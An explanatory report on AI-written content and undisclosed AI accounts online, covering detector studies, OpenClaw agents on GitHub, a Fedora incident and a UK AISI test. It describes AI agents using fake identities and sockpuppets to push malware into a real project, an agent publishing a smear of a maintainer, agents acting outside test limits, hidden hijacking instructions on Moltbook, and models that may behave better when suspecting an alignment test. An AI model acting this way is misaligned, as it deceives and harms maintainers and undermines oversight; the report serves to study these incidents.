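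Ibrahim and Zaki compared average detector scores from before ChatGPT with scores from 2024–25, without labeling individual posts. They did this for communities where people ask for information and for hobby communities. If a detector always rates one community's writing as too machine-like, it does so in both periods and the error cancels out. Scores rose by 0.053 points more in the information communities than in the hobby communities. Posts that GPT-4o wrote for a test scored 2.48 points higher than human posts, so a 2.1-percentage-point larger increase in the share of AI posts (0.053 ÷ 2.48) would explain the difference. The estimate was 3.4 percentage points when they used the model that was hardest to detect.

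This method can't measure the total share of AI posts, because if AI's share had grown by ten points in both kinds of community, the difference would be zero. Average scores fell in both, though more in the hobby communities, so something besides AI must have changed how people wrote or who was writing. The estimate is accurate only if that change affected both kinds of community equally.

Comments were harder to test than posts. Fast-DetectGPT distinguished GPT-4o's replies from human ones with an AUROC of 0.79, but it scored between 0.55 and 0.66 for three other models, little better than guessing. A second detector, Binoculars, could also recognise replies by Claude Sonnet 4. Neither detector showed that AI comments had increased more in the information communities, but AI accounts could have been using models that both detectors miss.

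The newest data are Pangram's. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the share of posts that Pangram rated as fully AI-generated:

| Platform | 50 to 250 words | More than 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

The marketing news site PPC Land also reports that Pangram rated 98.1% of the Reddit replies as human and 11.6% of the posts that started a discussion as AI. Ibrahim and Zaki's difficulties with comments are a reason for caution about the figure for replies, although Pangram is a different detector. If Pangram detected only half of the AI replies, their true share would be about 4% instead of 2%.

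The sample consists of posts seen by people who installed an AI detector and agreed to share their results. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the results are probably a lower bound because these users are more likely to block accounts that post AI text. But these users may also work in fields where AI writing is common, which would raise the results. Without a comparison group of other users, it is unclear which effect is larger.

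The two companies' figures for LinkedIn are far apart, at 41% and 81%. Part of the gap may come from the choice of posts, because Originality.ai picked nine topics while Pangram used whatever posts its users saw. The threshold for counting a post as AI may matter too. In an earlier study of 99 influential LinkedIn profiles, Originality.ai labeled a post "Likely AI" if it scored at least 0.5, according to PPC Land. That study put 53.7% of posts from 2025 in this category, but its sample was different, so comparing it with Originality.ai's other result doesn't show how fast the share is growing.

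Reddit's share may also have grown since the older studies. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of web pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

### Polished posts and automated accounts

A high share of AI text does not necessarily mean a high share of AI accounts. LinkedIn had the highest share of AI text in Pangram's data, but its members usually post under their real names and with their careers in mind. For years the site offered a button labelled "Write with AI", later renamed "Enhance post". Pangram concludes that people are more willing to use AI to write for them in professional settings than on anonymous platforms.

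Some detectors are designed to classify human writing polished by a model as AI writing. Sun and colleagues trained theirs partly on such text, so an article that its author finished and then asked ChatGPT to improve may count towards the 37% for Medium. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) also counts text as AI if Pangram labels it "mixed". The paper treats its results for X with caution because the posts averaged 125 tokens, compared with 536 for the campaigns' websites.

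Pangram's separate "mixed" label helps a little in distinguishing AI accounts from people who write with AI. It rated 23.9% of the long articles on X as fully AI and another 22.9% as mixed. But a person can also produce a fully AI post by typing rough notes into a chatbot and pasting the answer into LinkedIn.

To find AI accounts, researchers need to know which posts came from the same account. La Cava and colleagues found that AI text on Reddit often came from a small fraction of users. Those users could be accounts run by AI or people who used a chatbot for every reply. Ibrahim and Zaki collected no usernames because account histories might identify people in some of the communities they studied, which were for grieving people and survivors of abuse. This caution is reasonable, but it means their data can't be used to identify AI accounts.

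The evidence of automation is better for LinkedIn. A LinkedIn executive said in a post reported by Fortune (2026) that the company blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day. That figure is for attempts, not accounts, and a single program can make thousands of attempts. It also covers only blocked comments, so it doesn't show how many automated comments members see.

### People behind the agents on Moltbook

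On Moltbook, a site for AI agents, readers mistook people for AI agents. Human marketers were behind some of the site's most famous screenshots. Li also cites an analysis of the site's first three days, which described authorship there as "fundamentally ambiguous".

*When Agents Talk* reports that people also exploited the site by getting past the check meant to admit only agents and posting large amounts of spam. Some of their posts contained hidden instructions intended to hijack the agents that read them.

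Much of the activity was automated. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes, day and night. But the paper did not verify that the accounts were non-human and limits its conclusions to agent-like text.

Attention on the site was so concentrated that a few posts could have shaped its reputation. According to a study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. If people wrote or staged even a few of the most popular posts, the public would have got a misleading picture of what agents do, however many agents were posting.

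Moltbook's rules can't establish that its posts were written by AI. A detector trained on those posts as examples of AI writing would also be trained on spam and jokes written by people.

### AI swarms and their reach

The fox8 accounts were easy to link because they behaved so much alike. Later networks may be harder to link, according to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025). Menczer, who helped uncover fox8, co-wrote the article, which *Science* published in 2026. It describes swarms of AI agents that work together and adapt their behaviour to imitate human social life. It argues that language models let propagandists produce more without losing credibility, and that readers rate some AI-generated falsehoods as more human-like than those written by people. It calls the threat emerging and its ultimate effect "not predetermined". *Automated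 Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to democracy and development in Africa.

The main counterargument is that documented operations have had little reach. Comments now take little effort to write, but it is still hard to get people to read them. The fox8 accounts averaged 74 followers each, about 14 of whom were other fox8 accounts. The service that used Claude had more than 100 accounts and engaged with tens of thousands of people, on platforms with at least hundreds of millions of users.

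This is strong evidence about the operations we know of, but weaker evidence about the rest. Investigators found fox8 because its operator was careless, and a more careful operator might also have attracted a larger audience. Follower counts can also understate an account's influence, because people in a busy discussion can read an account's replies without following it. The Zurich accounts earned 137 deltas that way. The service that used Claude aimed for sustained engagement rather than viral posts, so a small audience may have been intentional.

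There is no clear evidence that readers ignore AI text. La Cava and colleagues found that it received about as many votes on Reddit as human text. On Medium, however, posts that Sun and colleagues' detector classed as human got more likes and comments than those it classed as AI.

But the warning is about whole democracies, and no known case shows an effect near that scale. The Claude case shows that one part of a swarm, a model choosing when each account should act, was in commercial use by early 2025, but not that the accounts changed anyone's opinion. Measuring that would require knowing who saw the posts, which platforms record, and what those people believed before and afterwards, which platforms would have to ask them.

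## AI accounts found out on GitHub

A maintainer on GitHub has to accept or refuse what an account submits, so at least one person has a reason to look at the account closely, whereas readers on a social platform can scroll past it. Two AI accounts on GitHub drew public attention within days of each other in February 2026. Kai Gritun's profile did not say that an AI was behind it. MJ Rathbun's account was open about being an AI, but nobody knew who ran it.

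### OpenClaw

Both accounts had links to OpenClaw, a free program that GitHub describes as a personal AI assistant. It runs on the user's own device and works through messaging apps. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025, and by late August 2026 its repository had about 388,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

An operator installs OpenClaw, connects it to a language model and gives it accounts. A file called SOUL.md describes the agent's personality in plain English. The model keeps no memory between sessions, so it relies on this file and others like it each time it starts. Scheduled reminders can start a session without anyone typing a prompt.

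The agent can also edit the file. Scott Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts from February 2026, quotes a line from the default version: "This file is yours to evolve." After a few weeks of such edits, an operator may not know which lines a person wrote.

No company can switch these agents off because, as Shambaugh points out, they combine commercial and freely available models with software that people have already copied to hundreds of thousands of computers.

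### Kai Gritun's email

Nolan Lawson maintains PouchDB, a database written in JavaScript. In February 2026 he received an email signed Kai Gritun that began, "I'm an autonomous AI agent". The sender offered to work on PouchDB's open issues and suggested starting small, according to CSO Online (2026). Lawson looked up the sender on GitHub and found an account created on 1 February. Its profile didn't mention AI, so he knew the account belonged to an AI agent only because of the email.

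Lawson works for Socket, which sells security tools to software developers and published the first report on the account. In *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, Gooding counted 103 pull requests to 95 repositories within two weeks. Socket benefits if developers worry about who contributes to the code they use, which is a reason to be careful with its interpretation of the counts but not to doubt the counts themselves, since anyone could check them on GitHub.

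The number of changes that projects accepted is less clear. Gooding reports that they accepted several, including changes to Nx, a tool for building software, and to a plugin for the code checker ESLint. CSO Online says that the pull requests led to 23 commits in 22 of the projects, but Socket's report does not make that connection. An account can also make commits in its own repositories, so counting its commits does not show how many of its pull requests projects accepted.

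The email gives a third figure, "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw", which is hard to reconcile with the second. If 23 commits are spread over 22 repositories, no repository can have more than two. The figure may be exaggerated, or "on OpenClaw" may mean that the agent used OpenClaw to make the changes. Maintainers might also have recorded some of the changes under their own names. "Several" is the only description of the total that all the sources support.

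The email is also the main evidence that an AI ran the account without supervision. The sender had something to gain from that claim, because Kai Gritun advertised paid help with setting up and managing OpenClaw, and a busy agent with a good record would help sell that service. An AI very probably wrote much of the code, but a person using a coding agent could have sent seven or eight pull requests a day and approved each of them.

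CSO Online reports that the accepted changes were harmless and had passed human review. The maintainers who accepted them may have suspected an AI and not minded.

### The XZ Utils precedent

Socket calls the account's activity "reputation farming", meaning that it builds a record of useful work to look trustworthy. Somebody could later abuse that trust, as happened with XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include.

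In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements to XZ Utils. Other accounts complained about the project's slow progress and pressed its overworked maintainer to share control. These accounts were probably sockpuppets, false identities used to support another account. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to publish new versions, and two versions from early 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. An engineer discovered it by chance in March 2024 while investigating why logins had become slightly slower. Many people suspect a government was behind the attack. As far as anyone knows, humans ran the Jia Tan identity throughout.

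Kai Gritun's record resembles the early part of Jia Tan's. An account with no history sent small, useful changes, had some of them accepted and then approached a maintainer to offer more. But Jia Tan worked on one project for more than two years, whereas Kai Gritun sent pull requests to 95 projects, averaging just over one each. There is no report that Kai Gritun submitted malicious code, asked for control of a project or used sockpuppets. It also volunteered to Lawson that it was an AI, which an infiltrator probably wouldn't do.

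The most important difference between these accounts and Jia Tan's is in permissions. A maintainer who merges a stranger's fix has checked one change and has not given the stranger the power to publish anything. Chiang (2026) observes in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that the malicious versions of XZ Utils came from an account the project already trusted. Limits on newcomers would not have stopped them. Twenty merged fixes in twenty projects might impress the next maintainer who looks at the profile, but they don't give the account Jia Tan's power to publish releases.

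Socket replies that this agent's intentions hardly matter, because it has shown how quickly an account can now collect a record that used to take years. Socket is right about the record, but its argument is less convincing about the kind of trust Jia Tan won, which depended partly on being around for two years. An agent can't shorten that wait, though it could wait on fifty projects at once, at little cost to its operator. That possibility is more worrying than the speed, but a two-week-old account provides no evidence about it.

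Reputation farming is also older than these agents, and often has more ordinary motives. In June 2024, three months after the discovery of the XZ backdoor, Pursell (2024), in *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs*, passed on a warning from maintainers about accounts that commented on or approved issues and pull requests that were already closed. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many people now have Claude find projects, look for faults in them and submit fixes, because recruiters look at GitHub profiles. Neil admits that this is the cynical view. If it is correct, most accounts that look like Kai Gritun's belong to people who want a job.

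### MJ Rathbun and matplotlib

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a change in a pull request to make one of the library's operations slightly faster. Willison (2026) thought the pull request was clearly AI-generated and noticed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emojis on the account's profile, a common joke among OpenClaw users. The account's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent.

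Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because Matplotlib requires a human to take part in every contribution and show that they understand it. He later explained that he had also closed it because he had found the possible improvement himself and written it up as an exercise for beginners, which took him longer than making the change would have. The project afterwards decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

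The agent's blog then published an 1,100-word article titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It accused Shambaugh of prejudice against AI and attributed his decision to insecurity. It used his past contributions, personal information from elsewhere on the internet, and invented details. The account posted a link under the closed pull request with the words "Judge the code, not the coder", according to SoylentNews' *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request*, a copy of a news report. That report says the agent "apparently" wrote the article, because a person could have written it or asked for it.

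The agent then apologized on the blog but kept sending code to other projects. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent, mostly where people had linked to its article rather than to his reply or the original discussion.

Shambaugh asked for help analysing the account's activity, and a reader showed him how to extract it from GitHub. The account had been active for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. The article attacking Shambaugh appeared eight hours after the activity began. No single person works like that, so the pattern is strong evidence that software ran the account. It is much weaker evidence that the software decided to write the article without being told to, because an operator who sent one instruction in the eighth hour would have left the same pattern.

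He also plotted the account's activity by time of day but learned little from it. The account often reacted to other people, so he thought its busy hours mainly reflected when American users were active.

### What the operator said

Six days after the attack, someone who claimed to be the operator published an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. Shambaugh's fourth post reproduces much of it. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

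| Matter | The operator's account | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing bugs | Instructed, using scheduled reminders that the agent managed | The pull requests are public, but the instructions are not |
| Writing a blog | Instructed, so that the operator could follow the work | The blog had posts before the attack |
| Answering maintainers | Left to the agent, with replies such as "you respond, dont ask me" | Nothing |
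| The attack on Shambaugh | Neither ordered nor read before it appeared | The timing and style fit this, but would also fit an order |
| Tone | Told to "act more professional", but only afterwards | A comment from the agent's account also puts this guidance after the attack |
| SOUL.md | Cannot say when some of its lines appeared | A copy that the agent posted matches, apart from several missing lines at the end |

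Between two denials in the statement, the operator writes, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which contradicts the rest. The operator presumably left out the word "not".

The SOUL.md file that the operator published contains no instruction to attack anyone. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions not to stand down when it is right, to support free speech, and not to be an asshole. Some lines have spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, and others read like AI text. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on.

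The statement appeared on the agent's own site, which is good evidence that its author controlled the account, but not that its contents are true. The copy of SOUL.md that the agent posted does little to confirm them, since whoever controls the site could have written both versions. Logs of the operator's messages would settle much of this, but only the agent's public actions on GitHub are available.

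Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that an operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. Much of his evidence counts against the last possibility. The articles came too fast for a person to have researched and typed them, and they differ from the operator's statement in style and in the kind of apostrophe used.

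Choosing between the other two is harder, because most of those observations are about equally likely under both. The attack was never repeated and an apology soon followed, which would be unexpected from an operator out to make trouble. But the operator remained anonymous, had a reason to play down any involvement and never explained why the agent kept running for six more days. Someone also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, though Shambaugh thinks it was probably outsiders. His 75% estimate is reasonable, but it depends heavily on what the anonymous operator said.

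In the first of the two February cases, the maintainer did not suspect that Kai Gritun was an AI until the account's email revealed it, and CSO Online's report names no operator. MJ Rathbun was obviously an AI from the start, but its operator came forward, anonymously, only after an offensive article and a week of publicity. Matplotlib's rule worked against MJ Rathbun because the account was easy to recognise as an AI, but nobody could have applied such a rule to Kai Gritun from its GitHub profile alone.

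### A contributor's account at Fedora

A case at Fedora, a version of Linux, is closer to the fear behind the XZ comparison. In May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on testing there, noticed strange activity by an existing contributor. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), Joe Brockmeier's article on the Linux news site LWN, reports dozens of cases in which the account assigned bug reports to itself after sending a supposedly related fix to another project. The account also closed reports and posted made-up answers.

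Some of the fixes were wrong, and one questionable change got into Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. Readers of *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* quoted passages in which Williamson said that the account had answered objections with generated justifications until the maintainer was overwhelmed and merged the change. The Context (2026), a less established source, says that the code was included in the 26 May release of Anaconda and that the developers removed it in the next release, on 2 June.

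It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports that the holder of the account the agent used denied any involvement and said his login details had been compromised. Fedora withdrew the account's group privileges. If the holder is right, whoever ran the agent did not need to build a reputation, because they had taken over his.

The evidence that an AI was involved is Williamson's reading of the account's behaviour, which is persuasive but weaker than a log or a confession. There is also no sign that the bad code was meant as a backdoor, and Brockmeier writes that the motive remains a mystery. Like the XZ Utils case, this one involved pressure on a busy maintainer, followed by a release that contained something it should not have. Kai Gritun's record includes no such pressure or release.

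### Tom on Wikipedia

In March 2026, a Wikipedia editor noticed that the account TomWikiAssist had published several articles and contacted it, and the account immediately admitted to being an AI, according to ForkLog. Editors blocked it as an unapproved bot. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that the agent, Tom, then complained in blog posts that editors had questioned whether it was "real enough" to choose its own topics. Tom had also filed a complaint about the conduct of human editors, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*.

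This operator used his real name. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent, said that Wikipedia was missing important subjects and that he had thought the agent could add them. He called the ban an overreaction, Gizmodo reports. He also said he might have suggested that Tom write about the episode, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*.

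That remark means the protest may have begun as a request from the agent's operator, although headlines presented it as the agent's angry reaction to a ban. Shambaugh's 20% is also worth remembering here, because the two cases look much alike from outside and only one operator has publicly said they may have prompted the complaint.

Some agents barely hide that they aren't human, as the account name hackerbot-claw shows. The account spent a week attacking the systems that automatically build and test software for large projects, and succeeded against at least four of its five targets, according to a StepSecurity summary that mttaggart quotes. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes the attack from the side of Datadog, one of the targets. Both companies sell security products, but Datadog was also reporting on an attack against its own code.

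### A coding tool told not to mention AI

In all these cases, an account had drawn attention to itself. A leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed how an AI contribution can go unlabelled through no fault of the agent. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the program has an "undercover mode" for adding code to public repositories without any sign that the agent took part.

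A copy of the leaked files, *source dump of claude code*, preserves the instructions. They require the model to keep Anthropic's internal information, including the names of unreleased models, out of commit messages and pull requests. They also forbid the phrase "Claude Code" and any mention that the model is an AI.

The mode's instructions apply only if the program identifies the user as an Anthropic employee, and finisky found in *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* that Anthropic removes the feature from the version it gives to customers. Finisky thinks its purpose is to prevent leaks, since employees often use Claude Code on public projects. That explains the ban on code names but not the ban on mentioning AI, because saying that an AI had helped would reveal no secret. Anthropic does not seem to have explained the feature publicly.

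An employee using this mode still directs and submits the work, so these contributions are undisclosed AI work but not necessarily autonomous. The leaked code does not show how many commits the mode has affected. It does show that a label can be missing because of an instruction, so the counts of Claude Code's commits, which relied on the label, may have missed some.

### Which accounts get caught

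Every agent in these cases gave people a reason to look into it. Kai Gritun and Tom said they were AI agents, one without being asked and the other when first asked. MJ Rathbun insulted a maintainer. The account at Fedora handled so many bug reports so badly that Williamson went through its history. A high volume of submissions also draws attention. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), maintainers said that AI-written reports of security flaws, many of them wrong or vague, were flooding their inboxes.

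An agent that sent three correct fixes a month, answered questions politely and never wrote to anybody about itself would have given none of these people a reason to investigate. Kestrel44 could be such an agent. The known cases give only a lower bound on the number of undisclosed AI accounts, so there may be very few undetected ones like this or thousands.

Selective reporting may also make agents look worse behaved than they are. Reporters have little reason to write about an agent that fixed a bug and left, so the share of known agents that insulted someone or submitted bad code is almost no guide to how agents behave in general. Hidden agents are not necessarily harmless either, because a good record can precede an attack. Jia Tan contributed helpfully to XZ Utils for more than two years before adding a backdoor.

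## Test agents that reached real platforms

When an agent in a test reaches a real platform, the tester has a log of the agent's instructions, every command it ran and usually the text the model wrote while working out its next step. Investigators can therefore compare what people on the platform noticed with what happened. Nobody has published a log of what MJ Rathbun's operator typed, or of the instructions behind the account at Fedora.

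The most detailed case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests new models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. One agent argued with a stranger on GitHub using two invented identities.

### The test and its conditions

The agents were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test.

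| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not separate incidents. The other five models had no incidents, but this is weak evidence that they misbehave less often, since they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in about 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did, would still have no incidents in nine runs about one time in eight.

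UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, to measure everything the models could do. In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly told the model that the intended route was off limits, which made the exercise very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). This mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI found that agents also went outside the test in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

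The agents had no instructions about whether to deceive people. Semafor points out that AISI was testing them on attacking computer systems, so to some extent they were doing what AISI had asked. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how an agent would behave when doing an ordinary job, such as answering questions about tomato blight.

### An argument on GitHub

After its permitted attempts failed, one Mythos 5 agent noticed that a machine in the practice network was contacting GitHub. It looked for a repository the machine might be downloading software from and settled on myNetwork, a real network scanning program whose developers were not involved in the test. Coincidental matches in keywords and network records had misled it, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

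Under the name miraholt31, the agent opened a pull request that looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained a hidden program for installing malware. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, came across it while looking for projects to help with, noticed the malware and warned the project. He told Reuters (2026) that more than 20 companies had turned him down for internships and that he wanted a better GitHub profile.

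Socket's *UK Cyber Test* describes how a GitHub user, evidently Demir, spotted malicious instructions in a related issue and ran the code in an isolated container. The code briefly gave the agent control inside the container, but the agent did not get out or obtain any passwords.

Miraholt31 denied that anything was wrong. The agent then replaced the hidden program with a new version while publicly claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake, iTnews reports. A second account, named Lena Brandt and supposedly run by an engineer in Germany, joined the discussion to say the code was safe. The agent also sent five file transfers under invented names. Two carried malicious files, and the others urged the maintainer to accept and release the change.

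Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He checked his suspicions with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. The creator of myNetwork then rejected the change "for security reasons". The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent had spent 34 hours on the attempt. The false reviewer resembles the accounts that pressured the maintainer of XZ Utils, although people ran those accounts, as far as anyone knows.

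### Who noticed what

AISI learned of the attack from its own security monitoring, not from the discussion on GitHub. On the morning of 28 July, the monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reading the agent's record within minutes and found the malicious pull request. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

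| Observer | What they noticed | What they missed, or what is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Demir | Malicious code in the pull request | That he was arguing with an AI |
| Creator of myNetwork | A security risk | Whether they suspected an AI is unknown |
| GitHub | Suspended the fake identities | Whether it had noticed them before AISI got in touch is unknown |
| AISI's network monitoring | Unusual data transfers | What the agent was doing on GitHub |
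| AISI staff reading the record | The whole sequence of actions | What the people on GitHub thought |

Demir believed he had caught a human hacker until AISI contacted him. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters. Participants in the Georgetown experiment similarly associated negative posts with people.

The creator's reason for refusing the change would make sense whether they thought an AI or a person had sent it, and Reuters could not reach them. UK AISI lists "caution around AI-generated code" among the things that prevented a worse outcome, so somebody may have suspected that an AI wrote the code, but a person could also have submitted AI-generated code. Neither report mentions anyone calling miraholt31 or Lena Brandt an AI. The review still worked because Demir could see that the code was dangerous without knowing who had written it.

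This case provides direct evidence for all three claims about an undisclosed AI account. AISI's record shows that a model produced the posts and that nobody approved them individually, and Demir says he took the accounts for people. By contrast, a researcher approved every comment in the Zurich experiment, and the claim that MJ Rathbun acted alone depends heavily on an anonymous operator. However, the only evidence that anyone mistook the accounts for people is Demir's testimony, which he gave after learning that they were run by AI.

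### What the record leaves open

An agent's log shows what the agent sent but not what people did with it. According to Socket, AISI could not determine whether anyone opened the five file transfers.

The log is also a less reliable record of the agent's reasons than of its actions. Models like Mythos 5 produce a chain of thought, text in which they work through a problem before acting. At one point the agent wrote that GitHub was probably real, yet it seems to have concluded that myNetwork's developers were part of the exercise. Anthropic had relied too heavily on such text in July, when it said that Claude models had attacked real systems in three other tests because they believed the systems were simulated. In its September analysis, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

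An account can also have more than one agent behind it. One Mythos 5 agent publicly posted the login details of its GitHub account for other agents on the same test, and later agents found and followed the instructions it had left. Separately, GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a GitHub account that another agent had created, according to Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*. The account's public history alone would not reveal that a different agent was using it.

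Readers of the published reports have to trust the organisations that selected the excerpts. AISI ran the test and Anthropic made the model, so both have reputations at stake, although AISI disclosed mistakes of its own. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. For the other Claude incidents, Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. The company statements and AISI's follow-up don't include findings from these reviews.

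### Replaying the attack

A complete record also lets investigators return an agent to an earlier point and see what it does next. Anthropic and AISI both did this and published their results on 23 October 2026.

When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The original attack was therefore not a rare accident for Mythos 5 at that point. But the 83% applies only to runs that get that far, and most may never do so. In the original test, 34 of Mythos 5's 43 runs stayed within the limits throughout.

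AISI's replays tested how the model responded to better information. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary, and the model continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona", which described real people as if they were simulated. Then they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

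The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another AI system, with no internet access, invented realistic responses to the model's commands, so the replays could not harm anyone. In separate runs, the researchers paused to ask the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when left to work, it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 replays. These results count preparing an attack as continuing it, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 83%.

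Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, and it often mistook a person for an AI, the reverse of Demir's mistake. In 90% of its answers it cited CLAUDE.md, a settings file for Claude Code. In 45% it cited pull requests that the maintainer had opened and merged within about a minute. A person who uses AI coding tools would leave both traces, so they are poor evidence that the maintainer was simulated.

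All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task. They have only indirect evidence for this because they don't know in detail how Anthropic trained the model.

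### Why newer Anthropic models attacked less

AISI also placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The table shows the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its chain of thought when it did not.

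| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
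| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its reasons suggest it might have if the task had been easier. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs but delivered malicious code in only 8%. Both figures could be too low because it often ran out of room for its long reasoning before the exercise ended.

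The improvement after Mythos 5 is limited to Anthropic's models. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra. Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated.

A model that recognises a simulation may attack because nobody can get hurt, which would make it look more dangerous than it is on the real internet. It may also look safer than it is if it suspects a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and holds back. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. They conclude that they cannot tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising the test.

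Anthropic puts more weight on training. In September, it reported that biased reasoning had declined across its released models. Added exercises in good behaviour may account for some of the decline, since biased reasoning fell on a separate test when Anthropic included more of them in a model's training. It found no single root cause for biased reasoning in Mythos 5.

Both explanations can be true. Anthropic's experiment is evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning, but not that this is why newer models attack less. AISI found that the models most likely to suspect a test were also more restrained, but this does not prove that the suspicion caused the restraint. Anthropic shares some of AISI's caution because, in its September replays, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

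The results also depend on the exercise. In a September replication based on another Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models attacked in 1% or less of AISI's exercises. Neither figure is a safe estimate of how often they would act this way on a real platform.

### Other agents that left their tests

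The September replication was based on a test in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic reports that 15 outside systems installed the package. The model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

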